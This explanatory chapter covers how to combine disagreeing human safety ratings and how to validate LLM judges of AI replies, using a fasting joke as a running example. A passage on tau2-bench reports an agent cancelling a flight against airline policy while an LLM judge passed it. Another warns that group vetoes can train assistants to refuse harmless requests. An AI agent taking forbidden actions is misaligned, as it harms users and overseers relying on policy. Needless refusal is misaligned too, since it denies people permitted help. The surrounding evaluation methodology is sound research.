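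A pilot can show where extra ratings would be most useful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this idea to automated tests, where the budget pays for questions to a model instead of human raters. In a 30-item pilot on a well-known knowledge test, differences between items caused about 80% of the variance, so it made sense to add more items first. Repeating every question three times instead led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same budget. On a human panel, the largest source of variance could well be the raters, and the company can run a pilot to check.

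The company can use more than one split. It could use 300 of its 6,000 ratings for a pilot, with ten people rating each of 30 replies, and then collect five ratings for each of 900 replies. That leaves 1,200 ratings, enough for 30 members of group C to rate each of the 40 jokes about their religion. It should choose these jokes by subject as well as by disagreement in the first round, because more than half of the replies will have had no rater from group C in that round. It should also leave the extra ratings out of the overall average, or give them less weight, so that 40 jokes don't dominate a score for 900 replies.

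Thirty people could supply those 1,200 ratings if each read all 40 jokes. Sixty people reading 20 each would give each joke the same number of ratings, include more of the group's range of opinion, and expose each person to half as many insults.

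## Combining ratings when people disagree

The company has to turn thousands of ratings into verdicts. Suppose 41% of the population would call the assistant's joke about fasting unsafe. Before choosing a rule for combining the ratings, the company should find out why people disagree, because a rule that works well for careless mistakes can work badly for sincere objections.

### Error, ambiguity and real disagreement

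Some raters may have misread the joke or pressed the wrong button. Others may have interpreted it differently, perhaps because they couldn't see the message before it. The rest may understand it the same way but disagree about whether it is harmful. Extra raters help with the mistakes and a clearer test item helps with the ambiguity, but neither will resolve the disagreement about harm.

Repeat ratings are a cheap way to detect error. The company shows some raters the joke again a week or two later, mixed in with other replies so they are less likely to remember their first answer. If every rater were guessing, with a 41% chance of saying "unsafe" each time, only about 52% would give the same answer twice (0.41² + 0.59²). If everyone had a firm opinion and never made a mistake, all of them would. We would expect 82% if people had firm opinions but pressed the wrong button one time in ten.

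A rater who misunderstands a joke may misunderstand it the same way twice, so asking for a second rating may not reveal that the joke is ambiguous. To find ambiguity, the company can read raters' reasons, or add the missing context and ask again. If the share of objections falls from 41% to 10% once raters can see the whole conversation, most of the disagreement was about what the joke meant. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed much more often about conversations with missing information, which suggests that adding context is worth trying before anyone argues about values.

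A third check is whether a rater's scores rise with severity. On a scale from 0 to 4, one person may use every number, another may use only 0 and 4, and a third may give 3s and 4s more or less at random. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of this, called responsiveness to severity.

Nobody can observe true severity, so both measures need a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. Mishra and colleagues took these labels from either trained raters who followed guidelines or the crowd raters outside the group being examined.

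The first measure, monotonic precision area, starts with the share of items at each score that are unsafe according to the reference. Suppose a group's shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%. For every pair of scores, we take the share at the higher score and subtract the largest share found at or below the lower one. We then add up these differences and divide by 6, the largest total possible on a five-point scale. In this example the differences add up to 4.0, which gives 0.67. If the shares at scores 1 and 2 were swapped, items scored 2 would be unsafe less often than items scored 1, and the result would fall to 0.53.

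The second, simpler measure, weighted recall area, is the probability that a randomly chosen item labeled unsafe in the reference gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item labeled safe. A group can do well on this measure and badly on the first if it separates the worst items from the harmless ones but uses the middle of the scale erratically.

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to DIVE, the collection of AI-generated images. Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area when judged against the trained raters, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Black groups did worst on both measures when judged against the rest of the crowd. In a separate set of toxicity ratings, groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision area than others.

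Black raters probably had low results because they saw something different in the images, not because they were careless. Their results were low only when the reference was everyone else's opinion, and young Black raters had the strongest shared view of any group in DIVE. Mishra and colleagues say that the measures aren't meant for excluding groups, and recommend looking at the items behind a low result. The measures are safer for comparing individuals within a group, where a rater whose scores follow neither reference, nor the scores of her own group, may well be guessing.

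### One joke under eight rules

Suppose the company has dealt with error and ambiguity as well as it can, and people still disagree about the joke. Fasting is central to group C's religion and common in group B. The joke seems unsafe to 30% of group A, 60% of group B and 80% of group C.

| Rule | Result for the joke | When the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of a panel with 40, 30 and 30 people from the groups | 54%: unsafe | Disagreement is mostly error, or the panel is exactly the body that should decide |
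| Mean score across the population | 0.77 out of 4: depends on the pass mark | People use the scale alike, and strong objections should count for more |
| Population weighting | 41%: safe | Every person in the population should count equally |
| Equal group weights | 57%: unsafe | Every group should count equally, whatever its size |
| Unsafe if any group's majority says so | Unsafe | Missing a harm to one group is much worse than a false alarm |
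| Only the people targeted, here group C | 80%: unsafe | Those people understand the harm best and bear most of it |
| A chosen jury, here four people from each group | Unsafe in 58% of juries | Somebody has a good claim to decide who gets the seats |
| Report the whole distribution | 30%, 60% and 80%: no verdict | Somebody else will decide and needs to see the split |

The ratings are the same in every row. Equal group weights give (30 + 60 + 80) ÷ 3, or about 57%, and population weights give 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 80, or 41%. A company could get the verdict it wanted by choosing the rule after seeing the ratings.

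It could also get one by chance, because a majority of five raters drawn at random from the population would choose "unsafe" about 33% of the time.

The mean score in the table assumes that people who object rate the joke 1 in group A, 2 in group B and 4 in group C, and that everyone else rates it 0. Unlike a vote, a mean reflects how strongly people object. It also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which is doubtful because people use these scales so differently.

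Averages are also easy to manipulate. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the example of a rater who thinks a reply deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. Honest scores would average 5. By giving it 0, the rater pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median, or middle score, would be 6 either way. But the same resistance to extreme scores means the median can ignore a strongly opposed minority. The median score for the fasting joke is 0 because most people have no objection, and it would still be 0 if everyone in group C found the joke unbearable.

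Taking the most common score can go wrong when a scale has several levels of "unsafe". Suppose 48% of raters choose "safe", 26% "slightly unsafe" and 26% "very unsafe". The most common answer is "safe", although 52% of raters chose some level of "unsafe". Conitzer and colleagues describe the same problem in a group choosing a restaurant, where the favourite loses because somebody lists its two floors as separate options. A company using a severity scale should first count everyone who chose any level of "unsafe", and then look at which levels they chose.

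### Extra weight for the people targeted

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) also argue for listening to the people a text may demean, whose views a majority vote can hide. The researchers' software estimates which group a text targets, then predicts how people from that group would rate it.

Fleisig and colleagues used ratings of online comments on a scale from 0 to 4, along with each rater's demographics and answers about their experiences online. Compared with a model without information about the raters, their model reduced the average error by 22% for individual ratings and by 33% for the amount of disagreement over a comment. For the average rating of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points. That is still a large error, because most of the disagreement is about whether a comment deserves a 0 or a 1. It makes more sense to use such predictions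 to choose which comments to show to members of the group than to treat them as the group's verdict. Fleisig and colleagues likewise describe them as an aid to more diverse data collection, not a replacement for it.

The software also has to identify the right group. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, it found exactly the right list of targets 58% of the time and at least part of the list 81% of the time. Some texts set two groups against each other, for example by claiming that one has harmed the other, and it isn't obvious whose objection should count for more.

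The target groups in the results included racists, teenagers and millennials. If a company gave extra weight to ratings from every group a text criticises, racists would help decide whether criticism of racism is safe. The company therefore needs people to draw up a list of protected groups before it uses this rule.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. The person responsible for a system describes who should sit in each seat on a jury, usually of 12 people. Software predicts how each person in an existing set of raters would judge a new comment, fills the seats with raters who fit the descriptions, and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up and takes the median of the juries' scores as the verdict. The spread between juries shows how much the score varies with which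 matching raters are selected.

In our example, a jury with four seats for each group would call the joke unsafe 58% of the time, call it safe 20% of the time, and tie six–six the other 22%. An odd number of seats would avoid ties, but the verdict would still depend heavily on who was drawn.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the same toxicity ratings from 17,280 people that the Google simulations used. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier's average error was higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the jury method's was almost the same for both groups (0.65 and 0.62).

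The allocation of seats can vary with the subject, so that women get more seats when a comment is about women's rights. The software can also search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict. With our joke, moving two of the 12 seats from group C to group A would reduce the expected share of objections from 57% to 48%. When such a small change would reverse the verdict, it suggests that the verdict depends mainly on how someone allocated the seats.

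Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries of raters, and the researchers could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, who were 74% White, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. These choices are sensible for judging online abuse, but 12 of the 18 moderators were White and all were under 35. There is also no particular reason to think that a jury chosen by one community's moderators represents people outside that community.

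### Testing the any-group rule

Group C can never outvote group A, however strongly it objects, so an attractive rule is to count a reply as unsafe if a majority of any group says it is.

The first problem is that each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm. The next table gives the probability that the rule flags a reply when opinion is split the same way in every group and most people think the reply is fine.

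| Number of groups | 10% object, 5 raters per group | 30% object, 5 raters per group | 30% object, 25 raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 83% | 16% |
| 30 | 23% | More than 99% | 41% |

If the company used 30 groups, as DIVE did, with five raters each, and only 10% of people objected to each of its 12,000 replies, the rule would flag about 2,700 of them, compared with about 300 if it used three groups.

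These false alarms matter more if the company uses the labels for training, because the assistant may learn to refuse similar requests. Mishra and colleagues warn that biases in how people use rating scales can carry over into training and lead a model to refuse harmless requests. But they measured ratings, not refusals, so their study doesn't show how many extra refusals a group veto would cause. The company would have to test this itself. Ideally it would use requests from the people the veto is supposed to help, such as "explain my religion's fasting rules to my colleagues", because the veto has backfired if the assistant refuses many of those.

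The any-group rule can also suppress what members of a group say about themselves. Suppose a member of group C asks for help with an article about abuse she has suffered, and the assistant's draft quotes the insults. Nearly everyone in group C accepts the draft, but 55% of group A calls it unsafe because of the insults. The rule then blocks it, because the largest group has a veto too. Raters may also misjudge an unfamiliar dialect. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to find a text in African-American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Without that information, raters from other groups might get a friendly reply blocked.

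Finally, the verdict depends on how the organisers define the groups. The earlier joke offended 80% of group C and 30% of everyone else, so the rule flags it if group C is counted separately. If the organisers merge groups B and C into "religious minorities", only 47% of the merged group objects and the joke passes. Recruiters often have to merge small populations to fill a quota, as DIVE's did.

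Supporters of the rule have reasonable replies to each of these problems. To reduce false alarms, the company can require a larger majority from a large enough sample. If it counts a group's objection only when at least 17 of 25 raters share it, the chance of a false alarm across 30 groups falls from 41% to about 0.3% when 30% of people object. The test would still detect group C's objection to the fasting joke about 95% of the time. But it would detect group B's, which 60% of the group shares, only about 27% of the time, so such groups would lose most of their protection. The company could set a lower threshold for harms that raters consider severe and a higher one for mild offence.

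Limiting the veto by topic would solve the problem with the article about abuse. If only the targeted group's majority counts, groups A and B can't block what group C wants to say about itself. Group C's majority could still block a member of its religion who wants to criticise that religion, so the company should probably exempt some uses, such as news, satire and first-person accounts, from the veto.

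Separate reporting goes further and removes the veto from the overall score. The company might report that 1.5% of replies are unsafe by population-weighted majority, and that a further 0.8% are unsafe only according to one or more groups, with a breakdown by group. This avoids treating the two as the same kind of failure. But the executives may ignore the second figure unless they have agreed beforehand what level is too high.

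Together, these replies seem strong enough to justify a limited version of the rule, with few groups, a high threshold and a restricted list of topics. They don't justify the version in which any majority of any group decides.

### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn individual votes, preferences or judgements into a collective decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which applies only when there are at least three options. People sometimes cite it as proof that no fair way of combining opinions exists, but it doesn't apply to the fasting joke, because a safety verdict usually has two options.

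For two options there is a much friendlier result, which Kenneth May proved in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majority rule is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions:

- It gives an answer for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters equally, so that swapping two people's votes changes nothing (anonymity).
- It treats both options equally, so that reversing every vote reverses the decision (neutrality).
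- It responds to changes of mind. A vote that moves towards one option never hurts that option, and it breaks a tie (positive responsiveness).

So every other rule for a yes-or-no verdict violates at least one condition, and we can ask whether the violation is justified. Weighted votes violate anonymity. Population weighting does this within a panel, but its purpose is to give people in the population an equal say.

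The any-group rule gives up both anonymity and neutrality. If 41% of every group objected to the fasting joke, the total number of objections would be the same, but the rule would pass it. If everyone reversed their vote, 70% of group A would object and the rule would still mark the joke unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that favouring one option can be justified when there is a presumption in its favour, as with the presumption of innocence. A presumption of danger is easy to defend for pathogen instructions, where one mistake could kill thousands, but much harder for jokes.

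A company might also use three verdicts, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "contested", and require two-thirds of the votes for either of the first two. This gives up positive responsiveness, since an item may stay contested after a few votes change. The loss seems harmless, because "contested" accurately describes a 41–59 split.

Giving up anonymity is easiest to justify when people have unequal stakes. If a person's stake is how much better off they are with their preferred verdict, the total benefit is greatest when votes are weighted in proportion to stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this result to Brighouse and Fleurbaey. For our joke, the verdict becomes "unsafe" once members of group C have more than four times as much at stake as everyone else. A difference that large may be plausible if the joke encourages harassment, but not if it is merely tasteless. Stakes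 are hard to measure, but they are the right quantity for the company and its critics to argue about.

Majority rule has a further advantage when the question is factual. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each is more likely to be wrong, adding people makes the majority less reliable, however representative they are. For example, if each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a coded insult in a reply, a majority of five raters will catch it 16% of the time and a majority of 25 only 2% of the time.

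Arrow's theorem applies when people rank three or more options, such as versions of an assistant. Arrow wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. The order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response is to relax the last of these conditions.

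The choice of method then matters a great deal. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, which we can call versions X, Y and Z of the assistant:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Version Z wins if each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Version X wins if we eliminate the version with the fewest first places and transfer its votes. If we compare the versions in pairs, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and Y wins if we discard the narrowest of these victories. A company that asks raters which of three versions is safest could therefore announce any of them as the winner without misreporting the ratings.

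Numerical scores avoid Arrow's result in principle because they contain more information than rankings. But this works only if one person's 3 means about the same as another's, and the responsiveness results give us reason to doubt that.

Yes-or-no verdicts can also cause problems, because many benchmarks combine several questions. In DICES, a "yes" to any of the 16 questions counted as an "unsafe" verdict. Suppose three raters each object to a conversation, one because it is biased, one because it is false and one because it is violent. All three call it unsafe. But if the company first takes a majority vote on each question, the conversation passes, because no question gets more than one "yes".

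List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem is general, since no procedure that meets certain minimal conditions can always produce consistent collective answers to logically connected questions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found that majority voting stays consistent if we can line people up so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no". Our three raters fail this test because each objects for a separate reason. A company should therefore decide in advance whether to start by combining each rater's answers across questions or all the raters' answers to each question. For safety, starting with each rater seems better, because the result then shows that everyone objected, even if their reasons differed.

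### How the rule changes a model

Developers also use human judgements to train models, often by asking people which of two replies is better. They fit a reward model, which scores replies to predict these preferences, and train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. How they combine conflicting judgements therefore affects how the assistant behaves.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method of combining ratings contains a hidden voting rule. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the method ranks replies by the share of comparisons each would win, on average, against the other candidates, which is known as the Borda rule. This rule favours replies that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That sounds good for safety, though critics complain that it produces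 blandness.

When raters disagree about which of two replies is better, many developers keep only the majority's choice before training. This changes the implicit rule for combining ratings to one that counts how many majority votes a reply wins. A narrow majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, and the training data no longer show that anyone disagreed.

Training can exaggerate a majority even if the developer keeps the split. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of the usual method as:

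new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β controls how strongly training pushes the assistant towards high rewards. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to tell the fasting joke or to decline politely before this training, and 59% of people prefer the joke. The standard reward model gives the joke a lead of ln(0.59 ÷ 0.41), or about 0.36. If β is 1, the trained assistant tells the joke 59% of the time, which matches public opinion. A larger β exaggerates the majority's preference, although nobody decided that it should. The assistant tells the joke 86% of the time if β is 5, and 97% of the time if β is 10.

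Direct experiments on classifiers, which sort comments, suggest that the choice of judges has a noticeable effect. When Gordon and colleagues replaced a standard toxicity classifier with the moderators' juries, 14% of classifications changed. Part of that change may come from a better prediction method rather than the make-up of the juries. A chatbot's behaviour may not change by a similar amount, because its training involves many steps after the labelling.

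Developers can preserve disagreement by limiting how strongly they train the assistant to maximize the reward, training separate reward models for people with different preferences, or having the assistant present more than one view. Halpern and colleagues also discuss tailoring a model to each user, but warn that this could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A more basic objection for safety is that a user who enjoys jokes about group C would get more of them.

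The data must also show which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but that two comparisons per person can under mild conditions. Ratings should therefore keep an anonymous code for each rater.

### Choosing the rule in advance

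The company should choose the rule for combining ratings before anyone sees them, because the rule can reverse a verdict. The rule should fit the judges chosen for each question: a majority vote among experts for matters of fact, a group's own ratings for harm to that group, and ratings weighted to match the population for how much risk everyone should accept. A single benchmark may need all three rules for different items.

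The written rule has to be specific enough that two analysts would get the same verdicts from the same data. For jokes about religion, the company might write:

A reply is unsafe if more than 50% of raters, weighted by population, call it unsafe, or if at least 17 of 25 raters from the religion it concerns do. The second test does not apply to satire of named public figures. If fewer than 25 members of the religion have rated the reply, its verdict is "not established".

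The fasting joke passes the first test with 41% and will probably fail the second. The company should define the groups, explain who decides which religion a reply concerns, and state how it treats ties, skipped items and "unsure" answers. Members of the groups should be able to object to how the company defined them.

Before collecting the real ratings, the company can test its rule for combining them on invented data and on the pilot ratings. This would reveal most practical problems, such as a threshold so low that the rule flags a fifth of harmless replies. If the pilot leads to a change, the company should exclude the pilot ratings from the final score. It can then publish a dated copy of the rule, or give one to a third-party evaluator if publication would help people cheat on the test.

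When the company publishes the results, it should include the score under its chosen rule and under two or three others, such as population weighting and equal group weights, along with the number of replies whose verdict changes depending on the rule. If 20 of 12,000 replies change, the choice of rule hardly matters. If 900 change, the company should also publish the split for each subject, and someone should read those replies before the executives vote.

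## Using a language model in place of human raters

Each new version of the assistant gives new replies, which the company needs to have rated. Collecting 36,000 human ratings for every update is slow, so many developers use LLM judges for most of the rating, as MLCommons did for AILuminate.

The company writes instructions, such as "decide whether this reply is safe", and a rubric that defines "unsafe", perhaps with a few marked examples. Software sends these to a language model with each user request and the assistant's reply. The model returns a verdict or a score, often with a short reason, and the software records it.

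The main attraction of using a language model as a judge is the price. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to judge 2,160 conversations twice each for $5.10, or about 0.12 cents per verdict. At that rate, the company's 36,000 ratings would cost little more than $40, compared with $16,200 for people at DIVE's rate, although a larger model would cost more. A model can also finish in hours, and it spares people from reading insults. It is usually consistent too. In Im's main experiment, the judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations.

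### Tasks with a checkable outcome

A judge can be consistently wrong, and Im could measure this because the conversations had checkable outcomes. They came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their bookings and orders in a database. The benchmark checks whether the database has the correct contents at the end. The judge saw the transcript but not the correct contents, and it agreed with the check in only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the check.

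In one of them, a customer asks the agent to cancel a flight reservation, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it.

Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 with a forbidden change like this one. The judge passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, passed six. When Im also gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people considered entirely correct. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether a change occurred caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55.

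A company should therefore check outcomes directly where it can. But the simple rule can't detect when the agent makes a required change incorrectly, and it missed 25 such cases. The human labels are also open to doubt. Im and a colleague assigned them, and their agreement beyond chance on whether the agent had followed the policy was only 0.306, even after they had discussed the criteria.

### Whose judgement a model carries

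An LLM judge's verdict on whether the joke about fasting is harmful can't be checked against a database, and it combines the views of at least three groups of people. The rubric's author decides what counts as unsafe. The people whose ratings trained or tuned the judge, such as AILuminate's policy raters, influence how it applies the vague parts of the rubric. The developer of the underlying model had also trained it to treat some things as offensive and others as normal, long before the company wrote a rubric.

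These people may not include anyone from group C, and running the judge more times won't add anyone from that group. If the judge calls the joke safe in 980 of 1,000 runs, the company learns that the model is consistent, but it can't conclude that 98% of people would accept the joke.

### Persona prompting

Persona prompting is an attempt to make the same model judge as different people would. The company tells the model to answer as, for example, a 50-year-old woman from group C, and repeats this with other descriptions until it has a simulated panel.

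Rastogi and colleagues tested a language model in place of human raters on DIVE's images. They used a version of Google's Gemma that is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave the model the same rating task as the human raters, either without further information or with the gender, age group and ethnicity of the people it was to represent. They then compared the model's ratings with the people's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order of harm and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

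Including the demographics raised the average correlation from 0.024 to 0.23. Ignoring ties, the model and the people ordered a pair of images the same way about 51% of the time without the demographics and 62% with them. Adding example ratings to the instructions made no overall difference.

Rastogi and colleagues call the model's ability low, which is fair, but no model could have matched these raters closely because their inter-rater reliability was only 0.24. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but both show how little the raters agreed.

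It is also unclear why the descriptions helped the model. Its correlation rose to between 0.216 and 0.252 for every gender, age group and ethnicity, so a description of any person may have raised it. Deliberately giving the model the wrong group would help to settle this, but none of the three versions the researchers compared did so.

Larger models do better, though not by enough to replace a panel. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters on 20 sets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas and other questions. Each model had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. The score is roughly:

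score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the real answers ÷ distance of an even split from the real answers)

Suppose 80% of group C calls the fasting joke unsafe. Assuming an even split would be off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 18 points, so it scores 100 × (1 − 18 ÷ 30) = 40. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8 across the benchmark. Ten models scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than assuming an even split.

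All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably score higher. Scores rose with model size, and across eight models they correlated strongly (0.94) with results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Giving the models extra time to reason made almost no difference to their scores.

Models did worse when they predicted the answers of a specific group instead of the whole population, which is a particular problem for safety ratings. The drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 1.5 for age, 4.8 for religion and 9.9 for how religious people were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so these drops are probably near the worst case.

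The other weakness comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but made them worse on the most divisive ones. Hu and colleagues say this is because the training rewards the single best answer. The fasting joke is contested and religious, so simulated raters are likely to be least reliable on it.

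*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) looks more encouraging at first. The researchers built 43,050 prompts from DICES and labelled them by gender, race, age and education. GPT-4o and two smaller models then rated how unsafe each prompt was. GPT-4o's ratings had a reliability of 0.87, and the researchers conclude that such evaluation can be "both scalable and demographically robust".

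But this reliability measures how consistent the model was, and Naseem and colleagues didn't compare its ratings with human ones. A model with one fixed stereotype of each group would also be consistent. GPT-4o gave slightly higher risk scores to prompts labelled White than to those labelled Asian (0.43 against 0.38), and to those labelled male than to those labelled female (0.41 against 0.39). DIVE found the opposite pattern in human raters, with White raters giving lower harm scores than Asian raters, and men lower scores than women. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rated material differed and the instructions to GPT-4o left it unclear whether the label described the person asking or the person judging.

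### What simulated raters leave out

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue more generally against this kind of substitution. They tested four models in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities, and described three problems.

Models can misportray a group. A model learns about a group from text written about it, and outsiders may have written most of that text. When the model answers as a member of the group, it may repeat what outsiders imagine a member would say.

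Models also make the members of a group too alike. If 80% of real members object to the fasting joke, 100 simulated members might all object. The majority verdict would be the same, but the simulation would leave out the 20% who don't object. If 45% of the group objected to another joke, a simulated panel that gives only the most likely answer would contain no objections.

Third, persona prompts essentialise people by assuming that their identity determines their views. In the studies of human raters, demographic groups predicted individual ratings poorly, and a persona built from age, gender and ethnicity contains little other information.

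Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people can take away marginalised communities' opportunities to shape decisions that affect them. This objection would hold even if the simulation were perfect. An accurate opinion poll can predict an election, but it can't replace the vote. A real member of group C can complain that the rubric ignores the worst part of the joke, refuse to take part, or tell a journalist what the company did with her answers. A simulation can predict her ratings, but it can't give the company permission on her behalf.

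### Comparing the model with a panel member

Perfect agreement with a human panel is too high a standard, because the panel's own members don't achieve it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the model matches the panel better than one of its members does:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
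2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees more with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. The model beats that person if its share of items is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
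4. The researcher repeats this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three crowdworkers, including Ana and Ben, rate 100 replies. The model matches the other two crowdworkers at least as well as Ana does on 92 replies, and Ana matches them at least as well as the model does on 85. To beat Ana, the model's share must be significantly above 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. Its share of 0.92 meets that requirement, so it beats her. Against Ben, the model's share is 0.85 and his is 0.90. The model's share is above the 0.80 threshold, but 100 replies are too few to rule out luck, so the model doesn't beat him. It passes if it beats the third crowdworker.

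The larger allowance for experts is debatable in safety work, since it makes the scarcest knowledge the easiest to replace.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from around 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one passed on nine of them. Results could vary a lot within a dataset. When the models rated replies offering emotional support to queer young people, all passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine aspects.

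The test has a serious weakness when the panel is divided. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority verdict. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to group A and the third rater belongs to group C. When the researcher leaves the third rater out, a model that labels like group A will agree with Ana and Ben more often than she does. The test counts this as evidence that the model can replace her, so the dissenting rater is the easiest to beat. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for tasks where minority opinions matter.

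The original test also requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in large panels. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one of them with the model's, and compares the inter-rater reliability of the two sets. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance.

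The experiments covered 18 models, including current ones. Even with the best instructions for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. No model passed on a set of hate speech ratings. On DICES-350, the human raters' reliability was just 0.20, and replacing one human rating with a model's lowered it further for 10 of the 11 models tested. Human disagreement is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, so allowing disagreement to rise by 10% would let reliability fall to 0.12, but Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered it to 0.06. Only Gemma 3 12B, an older and much smaller model, didn't lower it, so a company can't assume that the newest model is the best judge of safety.

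A pass also means little if the human raters barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human reliability fell below 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend using the test only when reliability is at least 0.2, a level DICES-350 barely reaches. Other simulations confirmed that a model can pass by matching the ratings of the larger of two groups. Running the test separately within each group solves this problem, but it requires at least three ratings per item from each group.

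### How 90% agreement hides 60%

A company that reports only overall agreement can miss this problem completely. Suppose it compares its judge with 1,000 human ratings, 100 of them from group C:

| Raters | Ratings | Judge agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Suppose group C marked 50 of its 100 replies as unsafe, and the judge marked only ten of those and no others. The judge missed 40 of the 50 replies that the group found harmful. Krippendorff's alpha between the group and the judge is about 0.05, hardly better than chance.

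Overall agreement also depends on who is on the panel. If group C gave 4% of the ratings instead of 10%, overall agreement would rise to 92% without any change in the judge. A company could therefore raise the figure by recruiting fewer people from the groups whose ratings its judge matches least often.

To interpret the judge's 60% agreement with group C, the company also needs to know how often the group's members agree with each other. If two members agree only 62% of the time, the judge does nearly as well as another member would, but if they agree 85% of the time, it is a poor substitute.

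### Validating a judge before using it

A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a fresh human sample. Nobody should have used these replies or ratings to write the rubric or tune the judge. The sample should contain ordinary replies as well as contested ones, and the company should set the pass mark before it sees the results.
2. Report agreement for each group, with missed harms and false alarms listed separately.
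3. Within each group, test whether the model does as well as another member would. For three groups, 100 replies with three ratings from each group take 900 ratings, or about $405 at DIVE's rate.
4. Repeat the check whenever the judge's model, rubric or instructions change. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the company should record the exact version. A major update to the assistant also calls for a new check, because its replies may fail in ways that the old ones didn't.

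A judge that passes can save people a lot of work. For example, it can screen all 12,000 replies while people read only the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. But the sample may catch few of the unsafe replies the judge misses. If 240 replies are unsafe and the judge catches 90% of them, 24 remain among the more than 10,000 it doesn't flag, and a random check of 1,000 would find about two. The company should check more replies on subjects where the judge has done badly before.

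A pilot with simulated raters may also reveal a confusing question, or a rubric that flags nearly everything, before the company pays human raters. Hu and colleagues say simulation can help pre-test policies, but caution against relying on it where harm could result.

Finally, a judge can extend a human sample to a much larger set of replies. Calderon and colleagues note that statisticians have developed several ways to correct estimates based on a model's labels. The simplest is:

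corrected share = judge's share for all replies + (people's share − judge's share in the human sample)

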